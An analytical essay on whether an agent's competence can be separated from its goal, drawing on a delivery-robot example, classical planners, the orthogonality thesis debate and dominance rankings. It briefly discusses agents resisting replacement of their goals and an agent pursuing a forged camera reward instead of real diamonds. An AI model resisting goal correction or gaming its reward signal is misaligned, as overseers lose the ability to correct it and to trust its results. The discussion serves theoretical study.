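# When a system's competence can be separated from its goal

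## What does it mean to separate a system's competence from its goal?

Some systems choose their actions using a description of what they are to achieve. A satellite navigation unit has an address, a planning program has a formula that the finished plan must satisfy, and a person may have the intention to run a marathon. People often distinguish such a system's goal from its competence, meaning how well it can achieve whatever goal it has. They rely on this distinction when they compare systems that pursue different things, give a capable system a new task, or ask whether a failure came from poor skill or an unexpected goal. It is less clear whether the two can really be separated, because skill at one thing is often no help with another, and some systems that reliably reach an end have no identifiable part that represents the goal.

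Psychologists make a related distinction between goals and habits. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that combine with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour, so a runner who wants to avoid injury will start stretching after learning that it helps. A habit need not change in response to new knowledge. Experimenters test for the difference by training a rat to find water in a maze and then moving the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, they count that as evidence of a goal.

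### A robot with four rooms to serve

A delivery robot works in a building with one corridor and four rooms. Its engineers could give it a planner consisting of a map of the building, a memory cell that holds the number of the destination room, and a search routine that finds a path there from the robot's position. Changing the number in the cell from 1 to 3 sends the robot to room 3. Or they could drive the robot to room 1 once, record the movements, and have it replay them on every trip. A robot with this memorised route has no map and no destination cell. On an ordinary day, with a parcel for room 1, both versions take the same path, so an onlooker would see no difference.

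The *mechanism*, written M, is everything in a system except its stored goal: its knowledge, its search or its reflexes, and its ways of acting. In the planner that means the map, the search routine and the wheels. The *stored goal*, written g, is the part that says what the system is to achieve and that somebody could in principle overwrite, here the number in the cell. The *goal set*, written G, is the range of goals over which one makes a claim about competence, for instance the four rooms. *Performance* is the score that the system can expect by the standard of the goal it holds:

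$$J(M, g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, g(h) \mid M \text{ holds } g \,\right]$$

Here h is the course of events that follows when M, holding g, acts in its environment, and g(h) is how good those events are according to g. The expectation averages over chance events, such as closed doors and slipping wheels. The goal appears twice in the formula because M stores it and it is also used to score the outcome. A planner with room 3 in its cell that ends up in room 1 scores badly, even if it drove well.

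The memorised route has nowhere to put a new goal, so we need a convention for what happens when we assign it one. The simplest is that the new destination doesn't change what it does. Its performance for room 3 is then the score that a parcel arriving in room 1 gets under the goal "room 3".

In classical utility theory, as Abel and Ho recall, stretching or shifting a scale of utilities does not change the preferences it represents, so the size of a single number means nothing by itself. We can therefore use J to compare two mechanisms under the same goal, but a larger J for room 1 than for room 3 does not show that a mechanism is better at room 1 unless the two goals are on a common scale.

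### Optimising systems and retargeting

Splitting a system into a mechanism and a stored goal assumes that it has those two parts. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead considers whole physical systems and assumes nothing about what is inside them. In Flint's definition, an optimising system tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations, the *target configuration set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If a programmer overwrites the estimate halfway through, the next steps correct the damage and the program still converges on the same answer. Billiard balls in motion don't meet the definition, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water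 doesn't meet it either, because the water merely stays where it was, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

Flint then asks which optimising systems are *retargetable*, meaning that a microscopic change can turn them into optimising systems with a different target. A robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot is retargetable, because altering a few memory registers makes the robot and vase together tend towards a different spot. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not, since no microscopic change will generally make it settle elsewhere. A tree lies in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

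Flint also combines the two cases by imagining a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the valley floor. The combined system is more robust than the ball alone, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. It is also fragile in new ways. Some tiny changes, such as a flipped bit in critical code, leave the robot inert. Others redirect it, as when reversing a sign in the right calculation makes it work to put the ball at the highest point, with all its skill at clearing obstacles intact. People mean this second kind of change when they speak of exchanging a goal and keeping the competence.

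The physical size of the change is not enough of a test on its own, though. The memorised route is also stored in a small stretch of memory, and replacing it with the movements for room 3 alters the robot hardly more than changing a number does. But whoever writes the new recording must already know the way to room 3. In the planner, only the destination has to be changed, because the robot finds the way by searching its map. So it helps to ask both how small the change is and how much knowledge of how to reach the new goal has to be added with it.

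Flint argues that a tree does not divide into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, even though it reaches its full size from many starting points and can regrow from a stump. If that is right, a system can be very good at reaching an end without containing a stored goal, and it is unclear what separating its competence from its goal would mean. The discussion below covers systems with a goal that could be overwritten, and systems like the memorised route that are useful for comparison.

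### Replaceability, ranking and attribution

"Competence is separate from the goal" can mean at least three things. A single system has *replaceability* if its goal can be replaced with another from G and it still performs well by the new goal. A *goal-independent ranking* orders several mechanisms by performance and is the same for every goal in G. In *attribution*, an observer works out from evidence which part of a system's behaviour is due to its competence and which to its goal. These are easy to confuse. A robot can accept any destination without there being a single fact about how good a navigator it is, and even if there were such a fact, an observer might not be able to infer it from the robot's behaviour.

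Suppose the building has two planners, and both accept all four destinations. The first has an accurate map of the end of the corridor with rooms 1 and 2, but an old map of the other end, so it takes a needless detour to rooms 3 and 4. The second has the opposite fault. Both perform well enough everywhere, so replaceability holds for each. But the first is better at reaching rooms 1 and 2, and the second is better at reaching rooms 3 and 4, so they can't be ranked independently of the goal. To say which is the better navigator, we would have to decide how much each room matters, and neither robot contains that information.

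Two systems can also be ranked when neither one's goal is replaceable. Suppose two robots replay the same recorded drive to room 1, but one has faster motors, and every goal in G penalizes driving time. When the goal is room 1, the faster robot delivers sooner. When the goal is any of the other three rooms, both robots deliver to the wrong door, but the faster one takes less time. The faster robot therefore scores higher on every goal in G, although neither robot can take a new destination. I would call this ranking real but limited, because it reflects only motor speed.

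Even when a system's goal can be replaced separately, its behavior may not show whether a mistake came from its goal or its beliefs. Suppose a robot that plans its route from a map is carrying a parcel for room 1 but stops at room 3. The cell that stores its goal may hold a 3, or it may hold a 1 while the map has the labels of the two rooms swapped. Both faults produce the same drive, so someone who sees only that trip can't tell which one occurred. An engineer can quickly find out by reading the cell and the map.

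The memorised route can be the easier case for attribution. Suppose someone leaves a cabinet in the corridor and the robot halts against it. The engineers know where the recorded route leads, so they can attribute the failure to the robot's inability to get round obstacles. They still cannot send the robot to room 3 without making a new recording. One might argue that only the engineers have a goal, and the robot has none. Attribution would then be even simpler, because all of the behaviour would be due to the mechanism.

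### Aristotle, Hume and the first planners

The idea that the same ability can serve good or bad ends is very old, and so is resistance to it. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the capacity to work out and do whatever achieves a chosen target. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble and is mere ruthlessness if the target is bad, but the capacity is the same in both cases. Practical wisdom, or prudence, requires virtue as well as cleverness, because practical reasoning begins from a premise about what is best. Aristotle holds that only a good person can see that premise rightly, since wickedness distorts it, and so nobody can be prudent without being good.

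In the terms used here, cleverness is part of the mechanism and can serve different goals, whereas prudence is a competence that includes its goal. These claims are compatible because Aristotle's argument about wickedness concerns mistakes about ends and doesn't claim that bad people are worse at finding means. If knowing what is worth pursuing counts as part of competence, as it does in Aristotle's account of prudence, then competence is inseparable from the goal more or less by definition.

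David Hume argues in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason does not determine a person's ends. Reason discovers relations of cause and effect, and the impulse to act comes from a passion, such as a desire or an aversion. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic alone would not motivate him. Hume writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He says a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Without one of these errors, he holds, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason.

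Hume argues that better reasoning could not by itself condemn an end, which removes one link between competence and goal. His argument leaves open whether a person reasons equally well in the service of every passion, as replaceability would require. Hume also recognizes that many desires depend on knowledge. If I want to do something only as a means, I stop wanting to do it once I learn that it will not work. The planner behaves the same way. It adopts the goal "reach the junction" because of its map, and may drop that goal when the map is corrected, while the number in the destination cell stays the same. So only the final goal might be freely replaceable. The orthogonality thesis, the modern claim that any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, is likewise limited to final goals.

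Computer scientists later built the division into working programs. STRIPS, a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, takes three separate inputs: a model of the world as a set of logical formulas, a set of operators that describe possible actions, and a goal formula (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). The program uses the same procedure whatever the goal. It first tries to prove that the goal formula already holds in the model. If it can't complete the proof, it looks for an operator whose effects would let the proof continue, and makes that operator's preconditions its next subgoal.

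Fikes and Nilsson tested STRIPS in a simulated building with a corridor and four rooms. Using the same world model and operators each time, they gave it three goals, and it solved them all: turning on a light switch (113.1 seconds of computing time), pushing three boxes together (66.0 seconds), and going to a place in another room (123.0 seconds). They give little weight to these times, but the plans also differed in quality. In the plan for the light switch, the robot climbs a box, climbs down, pushes the box to the switch and climbs it again. They attribute the unnecessary first climb to search heuristics that tend to follow one approach to its end. The goal could therefore be replaced, but how well STRIPS performed still varied with the goal.

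In *STRIPS*, the technical note that preceded the paper, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) grant that specialised programs can solve many problems without search. They propose treating such programs, which could include the memorised route, as operators that a planner can chain together for harder tasks. A real robot may well combine the two designs, with a planner choosing the destination of each leg and a fixed routine driving it.

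PDDL, a later language for stating planning problems that extends STRIPS, puts the two parts in separate files. In UMBC's *PDDL*, a set of university lecture slides, a domain file describes the predicates and possible actions and can serve many problems, while a problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. This division is less firm than it looks. Haslum and Correa (2024) show that it is quite easy to write one "universal" domain file that works for any propositional planning problem from any domain, which leaves nearly everything specific in the problem file. One can do the same to the delivery robot by calling a list of movements its "goal". The machine that replays recordings then has a goal that is very easy to replace but almost no competence, because the knowledge of the building is now in the recordings.

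### The goal set, the environment and the resources

A claim about separable competence therefore needs precise terms, starting with the goal set G. If G contains only room 1, the memorised route does as well as the planner, or slightly better if planning takes time. If G contains all four rooms, the planner does better for three of them. Another robot might have four recorded routes and a memory cell that selects one. Over those four rooms, its goal is as replaceable as the planner's, even though it has no map and does no search. If a fifth room is added, the same robot has no recording for it.

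The format of the store also limits G. Abel and Ho note that a goal in classical planning is typically a condition on states of affairs, such as "the parcel is in room 3". "Get to room 3 without ever passing room 2" also restricts the route, so it needs a richer language or a state that records extra information about the route. Abel and Ho also recount a theorem showing that rewards based only on the latest state cannot capture some ways of sorting courses of action into acceptable and unacceptable.

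The environment matters because J averages over what happens in it. In a building where nothing changes, the four recordings match the planner on every trip. Once a door on their route is locked, the planner does better than the recordings, provided there is another way round.

How widely a goal can be replaced also depends on the system's resources. A planner with a tight limit on computing time may find short routes but fail on long ones, so its goal can be replaced only with nearby rooms. Stored recordings can substitute for planning, but they may take a lot of memory. If the robot could tell at the start which doors were shut, a large enough table could hold a recording for every combination of destination and shut doors. With one starting point, ten doors would require 4 × 2^10, or 4,096, recordings, which is manageable, but thirty doors would require more than four billion.

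## Does the orthogonality thesis settle the question?

Writers on artificial intelligence often cite the orthogonality thesis to explain why a capable system might have any goal at all. The thesis is about which systems could exist, so it does not show that an existing system would stay competent if it were given a new goal. The arguments for the thesis are still useful here, because several of them begin with a single mind that can work towards many different ends.

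### The thesis and its restrictions

Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is roughly what a mechanism needs to score well on J. His brief argument is that an agent can search intelligently for plans to achieve any goal.

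Bostrom keeps his definition of intelligence narrow. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at arranging his life around it. He treats moral facts the same way. Even if every fully rational agent would recognise and act on them, an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to recognise them.

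Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence* (2013), calls the thesis false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!") and others are so complex that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what it wanted. He therefore defends a restricted version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is simple enough to use and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. This version compares one possible agent that has goal A with another that has goal B. Armstrong does not argue that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", so his claim does not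 cover what happens to the first agent if somebody changes its goal from A to B.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an Arbital article edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that optimises for it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than working out which actions would achieve it. A design that spent nearly all its computing power on continuing to want paperclips would satisfy the weak form but violate the strong one.

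### The payment argument

Yudkowsky supports the strong form with a story about money, which runs as follows.

1. Some aliens credibly offer a person a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip the person makes.
2. The person could work out how to make a great many. That takes answers to two factual questions: how many paperclips would result from a given course of action, and which course of action would result in a lot of them?
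3. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same two questions.
4. So such an agent can be at least as good at making paperclips as the person whom the aliens pay.

This is a comparison of two mechanisms. Let c be the goal of making paperclips and w the goal of getting wealth. M is the paid person's mechanism, and M′ is the mechanism of an agent that simply wants paperclips. The conclusion is that for any such M there could be an M′ for which

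$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,c(h) \mid M' \text{ holds } c\,\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,c(h) \mid M \text{ holds } w \text{ and earns } w \text{ by making paperclips}\,\right]$$

The left side is J(M′, c). The right side scores the person on a goal other than the one they hold, so it is not a value of J. We can't infer anything from this about J(M′, w), which is how well the paperclip agent would do if given the goal of getting rich.

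The argument requires a tractable goal, since no payment would help an agent achieve an intractable one. Yudkowsky's examples of intractable goals are making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero and making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The argument also assumes that the person and the agent face the same search problem. This seems mostly right. Someone paid a fortune per paperclip would still eat, and would study physics if that meant more paperclips later. The agent has the same reasons to do these things, so it doesn't need a separate curiosity about physics. But the person starts with knowledge picked up while pursuing other things, at school or in a previous job, and an agent that had only ever wanted paperclips might never have picked it up. The argument still works if M′ is a design that already contains this knowledge, but it then applies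 to a finished agent and doesn't show whether any ordinary course of learning would produce one.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that holding the goal adds no difficulty of its own. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if it were unable to notice how pointless they are, and perhaps that blind spot would impair the rest of its thinking. A person paid to make paperclips needs no such blind spot. Yudkowsky would count it against the thesis if agents turned out to have special difficulty continuing to pursue paperclips, or building successors that pursue them. He refuses to treat that difficulty as part of how tractable the goal is, because doing so would make the thesis true by definition.

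In the comments below Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, one reader objects that the story concerns how hard it is to accomplish various goals, whereas the thesis also needs a claim about how hard it is to hold them. The objection seems correct, so support for the claim about holding goals has to come from elsewhere. Yudkowsky points to formal specifications of agents that leave the utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) as a free choice. The simplest of these agents cannot modify themselves, but later work on "tiling agents", which can approve successors that share their goals, covers agents that reason about themselves. As of early 2017, the most advanced of these designs needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they considered. The designs are decent evidence that self-reflection does not force one particular goal on an agent,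 but weak evidence that an agent with realistic resources could hold every goal equally easily.

### A design for each goal, or one design for all of them

The weak form and replaceability differ in the order of two quantifiers. For the goals in G, they amount to

$$\forall g \in G\;\, \exists M:\; J(M,g) \text{ is high} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \exists M\;\, \forall g \in G:\; J(M,g) \text{ is high}$$

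where "high" means high by a standard that suits the goal g. On the left, the mechanism may differ from goal to goal. On the right, a single mechanism has to serve them all. Four delivery robots that each replay a recorded route to a different room make the left-hand claim true for the four rooms, yet none of the four can take a new destination. And the right-hand claim is still only that some such mechanism exists. Engineers who own a particular robot want to know whether theirs is one.

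A robot can handle a short list of goals by storing one recording for each, but this fails when the set of goals is open-ended.

Yudkowsky grants that a given design may suit some goals and not others. His example is AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, which is a theoretical agent that maximises reward with unlimited computing power. One can give AIXI-tl any goal that is a direct function of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, but it would be hard to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds in the world. Armstrong's earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* missed this and described AIXI as working for any utility function. A commenter pointed out that AIXI builds its own models of its environment, in whatever terms predict well, so nobody can write a goal about diamonds in advance and expect it to connect with those models. Armstrong accepted the correction, and in the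 published paper he instead pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal. This only partly solves the problem, because if a camera counts diamonds and sends the reward, the agent's goal is a high reading from the camera, which a good forgery could produce as well as a real diamond.

Armstrong's main argument about agents that could exist in our world also ends with a design for each goal. He imagines a being with unlimited resources that tries to design a realistic agent to serve some goal g. If the being could succeed, such an agent is possible. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must therefore accept that, for some goal, this designer would fail, and so would a highly motivated human society with a million years to work on the problem. The designer would certainly find the best agent for g that our world allows, but that agent might still be bad at achieving g. Armstrong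 answers this with a version of the payment argument, saying he finds it incredible that a well-resourced society bent on achieving g could not do so.

Two proposals in the earlier draft come closer to replaceability. One starts from the observation that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and that the gun does not change their intelligence. Armstrong suggests building both the threatener and the threatened into one system. A simple module measures progress towards a goal and punishes the rest of the system when progress is poor. The rest needs only to care about its own survival, so changing what the module measures would redirect it. This works for goals that a simple module can measure, as long as the rest of the system cannot fool the module.

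The other proposal uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if somebody acted in a certain way. A human-level agent with goal g thinks of possible actions, asks the Oracle where each would lead, and picks the best by the standard of g. Replacing g does not change the Oracle. Armstrong concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is compatible only with certain goals must believe that the Oracle would lose its predictive power when an agent with any other goal consulted it. That seems hard to believe. But the agent and Oracle together will do badly on any goal for which the agent never thinks to ask about the right action, so a shared Oracle does not guarantee equal performance across G.

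Developers might also choose the goal while building the system. Yudkowsky calls this "value loadability" and states, as a separate refinement of the thesis, that at least one feasible method of developing advanced agents leaves the developers free to choose the goal. This claim is about the method. For example, recording a route works for any of the four rooms, even though each resulting robot serves only one.

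Agents that satisfy the thesis may resist having their goals replaced. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that taking it would lead to more deaths. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. Bostrom expects intelligent agents in general to protect their final goals, apart from special cases such as an agent that adopts a new goal to win a partner's trust. An agent that resists a new goal might still serve it extremely well if somebody managed to install it, so we could not judge its competence from its resistance.

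### Whether some goals cost efficiency

Even a small penalty for holding certain goals would refute the strong form as Yudkowsky states it. In the Arbital comments, a critic addressed as Paul (apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose similar doubts the article reports) asks what "arbitrarily powerful" covers. A crude search with unlimited computing power can pursue any goal, but real systems have limited resources, so what matters is how efficiently they use them. Yudkowsky's proposed test is whether a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. The critic had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated.

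He suggests several ways in which a gap might persist. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which tend to spread for their own sake unless the agent keeps them in check. An agent whose only goal is to expand its influence could let them drift and save the effort. Another possibility is that information about the goal has to be present throughout the system. If the goal took up only 0.0000001% of a system's storage and internal communication, it could guide behaviour only at a large scale, and everything below that scale would have to be generic. The delivery robot's driving routine is generic as long as the goal is just a room number. If the goal becomes "take this tray of full glasses to room 3 without spilling", it also affects how the robot takes a corner, so a driving routine that receives only the destination is no longer enough.

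Yudkowsky replies that an agent that is 95% efficient would not be at much of a disadvantage against its rivals. The critic largely agrees, and calls the likely loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". In his toy calculation, two projects race and their productivity varies at random, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would still be the more productive one about 48% of the time. This concerns how much a loss would matter in a race, but any loss at all would still count against the strong form of the thesis. The critic offers his mechanisms only as possibilities. He mainly objects that nobody understands the matter well enough to be 99% confident, as Yudkowsky is.

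The worry for replaceability is that one mechanism might pursue simple goals at full efficiency but complicated goals less efficiently. The critic expects this problem to be more likely with human values than with paperclips. The size of the loss in practice depends on how a design separates its goal from the rest of the system.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, reads the strong form as a claim about the length of programs. If K is the length of the shortest program for something, the strong form implies roughly

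$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + \text{constant}$$

Taylor denies the orthogonality thesis. She argues that goals that reuse concepts the agent already needs for thinking are easier to add than goals that don't, so some pairings of intelligence and goal are more natural than others. She also denies the opposite view, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence rises. On her account, agents contain "oblique" parts that change as the agent thinks more but do not all converge.

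Her main model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among programs. For statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, its probabilities tend to become more consistent with its other probabilities over time, though these statements have no single correct answer. If extra symbols in the same system represent an agent's utilities, the agent's estimates of what is valuable will shift as it reasons, just as its other estimates do, and there may be no fixed part of the system that holds its values.

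Taylor also argues that one can shift complexity between beliefs and values without changing what an agent does. For example, a planner might think there is a 20% chance that a door is shut. If we double the weight it gives to that case, the probability rises to one third after rescaling. If we also halve its utilities for outcomes in which the door is shut, every expected utility becomes five-sixths of what it was, so the planner makes the same choices. Taylor notes that the payment argument depends on a similar exchange. The aliens get a person to pursue paperclips by changing the person's beliefs about what paperclips will bring, and those beliefs then stand in for a final goal in the argument. A more intelligent person might revise those beliefs, for instance by coming to doubt that the aliens will pay.

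One reader replied that the weak form survives these arguments, since any coherent utility function over an accurate picture of the world should still be possible for some arbitrarily intelligent agent. Taylor argues against the strong form and diagonality, so this reply mostly identifies what the arguments leave intact. Another reader argued that if an undecidable statement matters for pursuing a goal, the goal is less tractable to that extent, and the strong form already makes an exception for intractable goals. This seems a good answer when the agent is uncertain about how to reach the goal, but not when further thought changes what the agent takes the goal to be. That can happen when a better world model leaves the goal's terms without a clear meaning.

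Taylor also gives simpler cases in her replies. Animals whose brains are too simple for social life tend not to have social values, and animals that cannot do mathematics do not value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. Bostrom's exception for very simple systems seems to cover these cases, because they concern the minimum intelligence a goal requires. They do not show that more intelligence would remove a goal the animal already has. Taylor guesses that the connection is strong, with intelligence and values about 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, while a reader guesses 60. She concedes that it is unclear what the number measures.

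If she is right about a particular system, that system has nothing like the planner's destination cell, which keeps its number when the map changes. An engineer who wanted to redirect the system would also have to alter its beliefs. That is a problem for replaceability in that system, but it doesn't count against building a planner with a destination cell.

### The objection that intelligence is value-laden

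Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to separating knowledge from values because, he argues, the two evolved together in living things. An animal's eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the background, and a bitter taste works both as a prediction of illness and as a reason to spit the berry out. Values therefore filter for what is relevant. He thinks any intelligence in the real world needs such filters because there are far too many possibilities to examine one by one. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would face 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer built from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible word sequences. An agent that kept a neutral model of the world and consulted a separate goal only at the end would never finish examining the possibilities.

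The calculation rules out exhaustive search, which nobody proposes. An agent can work out what is relevant from its goal. When the delivery robot's destination is room 3, its search can favour stretches of corridor that bring it closer to room 3, and the same rule favours different stretches when the destination changes. Another reply comes from the payment argument. People's attention evolved for food and danger, but someone who took the aliens' money would soon start noticing wire.

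Heylighen anticipates the appeal to rules of thumb and answers that they tend to depend on the type of problem. This objection has some force against replaceability, though little against the weak form. A chess program typically narrows its search with an evaluation function that estimates how good a position is for winning. If we change its goal to promoting as many pawns as possible, whatever the result, the program can still apply the rules and search, but its evaluation function is now a misleading guide to which positions are worth examining. A competent pawn-promoting program could certainly exist, but this program would not become one until somebody supplied or trained a new evaluation function.

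Heylighen applies the argument to large language models. They learn by predicting human text, so he thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and "the assumed orthogonality of knowledge and values does not apply" to them. He puts the chance that such a model would propose feeding people into a paperclip factory at zero. But he also writes that these models get their goals from users' prompts, that some users will ask for help with bombs or blackmail, and that developers must add guardrails that users may be able to bypass. If so, the models' knowledge can serve ends that conflict with most of the text they learned from. His account gives a reason to expect certain values by default, but it does not establish that the knowledge is useless without them.

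### Possible designs and likely ones

A reader of the Arbital article complains that the orthogonality thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they apply it. The thesis is a tautology if the range of goals means whatever goals a powerful agent can have. If the range instead includes every goal that present theory has not ruled out, the thesis is probably false, because future theorems may rule out more. The reader's example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The vast size of the space of possible minds is, by itself, a poor reason to think that a highly capable mind could have preferences like these.

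Yudkowsky concedes something close to this about arguments from the size of that space. A similar argument would suggest that some mind believes 2 + 2 = 5, but that is no reason to expect such a mind to be capable. He relies more on the arguments about payment, stability and explicit designs, which do not support circular preferences in the same way. He is also arguing against a limited claim, that every sufficiently intelligent machine will arrive at the same goal, such as valuing all sapient life, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute it, however rare.

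The orthogonality thesis is not enough to forecast which goals AI systems will have. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible and still be hard to build, even for someone who knows how to make the intelligent part. In the earlier draft, Armstrong treats the thesis for now as partly a description of ignorance, and he expects it to narrow as people learn how AI systems will actually be created. He writes that by the eve of the first ones it will have "pretty much collapsed", and that although an AI with any goal will remain possible in theory, the likely outcome will be an AI with the goals its designers wanted or with some particular error.

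Likelihood bears similarly on whether a system's goal can be replaced. If nine in ten delivery robots on the market have planners, somebody who buys one second-hand has a reason to think it will go to room 3 on request, whereas the mere possibility of robots with planners gives no such reason. Inspecting the robot's memory would give the buyer a better reason than the market figure does.

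## When is one mechanism at least as competent as another across a range of goals?

A buyer choosing between delivery robots that all accept new destinations can easily pick the best navigator if one robot does at least as well as the others for every room. Often none does, as with the two planners that each had an old map of one end of the corridor. But under some conditions, two mechanisms must rank in the same order for every goal. Much recent work on language models in effect checks how nearly one of those conditions holds.

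### Dominance

Mechanism A *dominates* mechanism B on a goal set G if A performs at least as well as B for every goal in G and better for at least one:

$$J(A,g)\ge J(B,g)\ \text{ for all } g\in G,\qquad J(A,g)>J(B,g)\ \text{ for some } g\in G$$

Three robots deliver parcels. P plans with a good map, Q plans with a worse map, and S replays a memorised route to room 1. The score is the share of parcels that reach the right room on time. S takes every parcel to room 1, but the people there get 30% of the parcels meant for other rooms to the right room on time.

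| Mechanism | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, planner with a good map | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Q, planner with a worse map | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| S, memorised route | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

P dominates Q despite the tie for room 3, because P is better for the other three rooms. S is better than P for room 1 and P is better for the rest, so neither dominates the other and they are incomparable. Q and S are incomparable too. Dominance is therefore only a *partial order*. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, but some pairs have no ranking.

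Adding goals to G can make two comparable mechanisms incomparable, but not the reverse. Both planners dominate S if the buyer has no parcels for room 1, while S dominates both planners if all the parcels go there. If two mechanisms are equally likely to score higher on each goal, independently of the other goals and with no ties, the chance that one of them scores higher on all four goals is 2 × (1/2)^4, or one in eight. On twelve goals it is one in 2,048. Dominance over many goals is therefore rare unless performance on one goal is related to performance on another.

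A buyer can get a complete ranking by weighting the rooms. Let w be the share of parcels addressed to room 1. P scores 0.8 however the parcels divide, and S scores 0.3 + 0.7w, so S overtakes P once w exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. If the other three rooms share the remaining parcels equally, S overtakes Q at about 48%. No set of weights puts Q above P. In general, A does at least as well as B on every weighted average exactly when it does at least as well for every single goal, because a weighting can put all the weight on one goal. People who disagree about the importance of the rooms can therefore still agree that P is better than Q. To rank P and S, they have to settle the weights first, and averaging over all possible goals raises further difficulties. The engineers might also avoid the choice by building a robot that replays S's route for room 1 and plans like P otherwise. It would score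 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 and dominate both.

Animals can be incomparable in the same way. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes how desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked. This method would do very badly in a forest, where there are obstacles to get round and landmarks to steer by. The paper uses the ants to illustrate a dispute between intelligence realists, who hold that we can rank all systems by one universal capacity, and pluralists, who think there are many capacities with no common measure. Pluralists deny that an ant and a person finding their way home are even solving the same problem. Dominance requires less than realism does, since it never adds up scores for different goals. But it does require a goal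 by which we can score both mechanisms, so a thoroughgoing pluralist would still reject it for an ant and a person.

### Goals of different difficulty

Checking whether one system dominates another doesn't require a common scale for different goals, but averaging across goals does, and so does comparing systems that hold different goals. Suppose there is a fifth room whose only entrance is a fire door that is shut on 60% of days. P holds the goal "room 5" and delivers 36% of its parcels. Q holds the goal "room 2" and delivers 70%. Q has the higher score, but P's 36% is close to the 40% maximum that any robot of this kind could deliver to room 5.

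One remedy is to divide by the best achievable score:

$$N(M,g)=\frac{J(M,g)}{J^*(g)},\qquad J^*(g)=\max_{M'}J(M',g)$$

If a perfect robot could deliver every parcel to room 2, Q's normalised score is 0.7 and P's is 0.36/0.4, or 0.9. The division removes the effect of the ceiling. It also removes the effect of the units, since doubling all the scores for a goal doubles both the numerator and the denominator.

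The zero point is still arbitrary, though. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that random guessing typically scores 25% on a test with four options per question. Scores of 40% and 55% are 15 and 30 points above chance, so the second is twice as good if we measure from chance. If we instead divide both scores by 100%, the second is less than 1.4 times as good. We could subtract the guesser's score from both the numerator and the denominator, provided we know what counts as guessing. For rooms 2, 3 and 4, S's 0.3 might serve as the baseline, because a robot can get it without knowing where those rooms are.

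The best achievable score also depends on which mechanisms we include in the comparison. If somebody invents a robot that opens fire doors, the best score for room 5 rises to 1.0 and P's normalised score falls from 0.9 to 0.36, although P has not changed. In tests of AI models, 100% is a convenient stand-in for the best score, but Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a test can prevent even a perfect model from reaching 100%.

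Two goals with the same best score can also differ in difficulty. A perfect robot would deliver every parcel to a room at the centre of a maze, but most planners would fail. A score of 0.7 would be impressive for that room and mediocre for room 2. Dividing each score by the best possible score doesn't correct for this, because the best possible score is 1 for both rooms.

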